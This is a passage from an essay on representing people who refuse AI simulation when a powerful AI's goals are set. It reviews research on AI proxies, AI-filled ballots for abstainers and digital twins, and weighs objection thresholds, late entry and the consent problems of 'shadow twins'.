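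Low and colleagues reported two discouraging findings in May 2026, when the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations. First, opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users resembled one another more than opinions based on an interview about the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for the interview-based opinions, though there were only 33 of those. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Second, longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive, so the model may have been supplying its own view of the topic instead of the user's.

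Low and colleagues also found that users rarely correct their agents. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one, even though the site emails users each week about something their agent did. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied. But correcting the notes changes only what the agent writes in future, not its earlier contributions. In a process that runs once, such a correction would come too late to affect the result. Builders who use proxies could avoid this problem by showing each refuser her proxy's answers and counting them only after she approves.

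People seem to prefer being represented by an AI agent to handing their views to a central system. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans help divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. They thought sending an agent was about as fair as speaking for themselves.

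The gap between 7.6 and 6.9 is more interesting for refusers. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap. Something else about not being there bothered them, even though they had signed up to be represented. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

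Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 deliberations among agents representing invented people. Agents had more influence over the budget if their instructions told them to write at length or to cooperate less, and agents running on one company's model did better than those on another's. A refuser's say shouldn't depend on how well she writes instructions or which model she can afford, so builders would need to give every proxy the same model and word limit.

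### Objecting to the result, or joining late

Some refusers want nothing to do with the builders until there is something definite to judge. If the builders publish the proposed goals and allow six months for objections before the AI acts on them, a refuser can respond without having told anyone anything beforehand. She also knows what she is responding to, which she couldn't when she was invited.

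A refuser may like most of the goals and hate one, so the builders should let her object to that one alone. A single objection shouldn't be a veto, but if the builders merely file it, she has no say. They could set a threshold, as Iraq did for rejecting its constitution. If 15 objections out of 100 sent a goal back for another round, the 20 refusers could together force a rethink, but none of them could do so alone. Objections about how the AI treats the objector herself could take effect without meeting a threshold, along the lines of Cederborg's rule about preferences concerning other people.

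All of this assumes that people can understand the goals. A right to object is meaningful only if the builders can explain in ordinary language what the AI will do differently.

A chance to join later helps a different group, those whose reasons for refusing may change. Someone who distrusts the builders may change her mind after watching them for five years, and someone who fears for her copy may agree to be simulated if researchers establish that simulations feel nothing. Habermolt is one example of how late entry might work. Its deliberations have no rounds and no fixed closing date. When somebody adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking and works out the winner again. The statement stays there until the agents move it up or down.

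The 80 participants might object that latecomers can choose with hindsight. The builders could answer this by letting everyone revise, as Habermolt does. A harder problem is that late entry helps only while the goals can still change, and by then the AI may already have done things that can't be undone. A refuser who plans to wait would be wise to send in a ballot as well.

### Filling in ballots for people who stayed away

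Every route so far requires the refuser to do something. Builders might prefer to ask nothing of her and build an AI proxy from whatever they can find out about her. Researchers have tried this for voters who don't turn up.

In 2023 residents of the Swiss town of Aarau decided how to spend part of the town's budget, with each voter spreading ten points over at least three of 33 projects. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) studied the ballots of 252 voters who had also filled in surveys before and after the vote. None of the 252 had abstained, so the researchers used the surveys to pick out people who resembled typical abstainers, with little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. They removed those people's ballots and had language models fill in new ones from the survey answers.

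The replacement ballots matched the voters' own poorly. When the researchers compared how the models and the voters had ranked pairs of projects, the match was about 6%. It was 28% in a survey with only five projects and 84.5% in American national elections, which offered two choices. Someone's ideology is usually enough for a model to predict which of two parties they support, but not whether they want a new playground.

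The collective results matched far better, at about 70% on average under two proportional counting methods. One of these, equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they voted for. Cheap projects need few supporters to win under this method, so many of them win regardless of who votes. In Aarau, 84% of the winning projects still won when 80% of the voters were missing. Part of the collective match therefore comes from the counting method and isn't evidence that the proxies predicted voters' preferences accurately.

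Majumdar and colleagues then measured how much of the loss caused by missing voters the proxies could reverse. If absences lower the match with the full result by 20 points and proxies raise it by 10, the proxies have recovered half the loss. With 94 proxies standing in for 126 people of low political engagement, the recovery was up to 50% greater than with proxies for randomly chosen voters. Proxies for typical abstainers mostly restored projects that should have won, while proxies for random voters mostly removed projects that shouldn't have.

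The models in the study, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, are old, and current ones might fill in the ballots better. But a better model would still need information about the voter. The people of Aarau had told the researchers in a survey which kinds of project they favoured, and the match on individual ballots fell most when the models didn't have those answers. Someone who refuses simulation to protect her privacy is unlikely to have filled in the survey.

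Majumdar and colleagues intended their proposal for people who would like to vote but meet some obstacle. They write that AI representation may be neither relevant nor desired where abstention is conscious and deliberate. Most refusers abstain deliberately, so this limit matters more than any of the numbers. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), which reports on the same line of work, adds that abstaining voters often have legitimate reasons and that their stand can send a powerful message for change.

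A proxy would erase that message. If software had filled in a ballot for every Italian who stayed away from the 2025 referendum, turnout would have been 100% and the boycott would have been impossible. Similarly, 20 people who refuse to be simulated show that a fifth of the population wouldn't go along with the project. If the builders fill in replies for them, they can announce that everybody was represented.

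### How much of a person is in a proxy?

Supporters of *augmented democracy* want each citizen to have a digital twin, a personal AI model that could study hundreds of proposals and perhaps vote on them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested the idea with 267 volunteers in Brazil, who chose between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. Language models trained on data from half of the volunteers predicted the other half's choices correctly about 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This was generally more accurate than assuming that left-wing people always want Lula's policies and right-wing people always want Bolsonaro's.

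These predictions used only facts such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning. Two left-wing graduates of the same age and sex from the same city would therefore get identical twins, even if one of them cared about nothing but fishing rights. The models also did worse for conservatives and for people without a college education, so the errors didn't fall evenly. (This part of the October 2026 thesis first appeared as a paper in 2024 and uses models from that time.)

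The same models were much more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The popularity of each policy among a random 5% of the volunteers accounted for about 30% of the variation in its popularity among all the volunteers. When Gudiño-Rosero added the models' predictions for some of the other volunteers, this rose to about 75%.

Predictions of a person's survey answers are more accurate when they draw on more detailed information about that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports on agents that researchers built from long interviews. These agents predicted people's survey answers 83% as accurately as the people themselves repeated those answers two weeks later. The figure was 86% when survey data was added to the interviews, and 74% for agents given only demographic facts.

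Ahn and colleagues show how a model can get a high score without knowing much about the person. If nearly everybody agrees with a statement, a model that always predicts agreement will usually be right. They compared digital twins with a rule that predicts the average answer for everyone. In a test similar to the one with the interviews, the rule reached 92.6% of people's own consistency and the twins reached 89%. The rule did better in all four datasets. Giving the models more information about each person helped only a little, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1.

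The twins did better on questions about which policies people support, recovering roughly a quarter of what was stable and particular to each person. Value-setting questions might be more like these than like questions about shopping. Still, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same pattern in personality questionnaires, where models with low average error often stayed close to what is typical of people in general. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that predicting answers well doesn't establish how far researchers can cut back on asking people.

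This weakens the practical case for building a proxy for someone against their will. The proxy would mostly give its builders the average opinion, which they can estimate without modelling that person.

### A say or only an estimate?

Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, call a model of a person's mind made without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent a *shadow twin*. They also warn of "simulation without participation", in which an institution consults a model of people instead of the people themselves. In their example, a clinic tests treatments on a model of a patient called Diego. Diego says that involving his family would do harm, but the model predicts that it would help. If the staff believe the model, they are predicting what Diego needs instead of asking him. Bonagiri and colleagues expect institutions to be tempted by this because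 real people are slower, more expensive and more likely to resist.

They think simulated publics can supplement participation as long as they don't replace it. They also argue that consent to the use of one's data is not consent to being modelled, so builders of a simulation couldn't rely on a box that a refuser once ticked for a social media company. They want people to be able to decline a digital twin without losing access to work, education, care or public services. A say in the goals of a very powerful AI seems at least as important as any of those.

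A defender of shadow twins might reply that today's models are not yet good enough. If a future proxy predicted a refuser's vote perfectly, the AI would end up with the same goals as if she had voted, so it's fair to ask what she would have lost.

A bank might work out, correctly, that a customer would like to give £50 to a lifeboat charity, and send the money from her account. The charity gets what she would have given, but she hasn't given anything. The bank has spent her money well but has taken a decision that belonged to her. She might have wanted to wait a month, attach a letter, or keep the £50 for no good reason.

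A proxy built against a person's will doesn't give her a say, however accurate it is, because the input comes from the builders. She can't correct that input or withhold it, since they built the proxy when she refused to provide her own. If she later changes her mind, the proxy won't reflect the change unless the builders keep watching her. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that we might not want AI to replace human participation entirely even if each agent were reliably aligned with its user. The case against replacing human participation is stronger when the person never became a user.

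The proxy provides an estimate, which is better than nothing in one respect. If the builders drop a refuser, the AI may neglect her interests through ignorance, and a reasonable guess about them could prevent some of that. The builders could guess without modeling her, by estimating what refusers as a group want from the statements that some of them have sent in. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that if twins of individual citizens prove too hard to govern safely, designers could instead build twins from the public records of elected politicians.

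Builders who use estimates should at least let people check them. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, built a teaching tool that predicts how far each of 90 interviewed people would support a draft policy. It pairs each prediction with a recording of the person explaining their views, so users can judge whether the prediction is plausible. If a refuser has written only a paragraph, builders could display it beside the estimate of her view, and they should replace the estimate with anything more she sends.

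Adding estimates to the count would still be risky. In the first vote among the 100 people, the 80 simulations split 48 to 32 in favour. Suppose ten of the 20 refusers send in ballots, all against, and the other ten send nothing.

| How the builders treat the ten silent refusers | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out of the count | 48 | 42 |
| Assume they resemble the 80 participants | 54 | 46 |
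| Assume they resemble the ten refusers who wrote | 48 | 52 |

The proposal passes under either of the first two rules and fails under the third. The builders' assumption about ten people who have said nothing would decide the matter. The estimates are still useful for showing the builders that the result depends on people they haven't heard from. Before fixing the AI's goals for good, the builders could ask those ten again, in whatever form they will accept.
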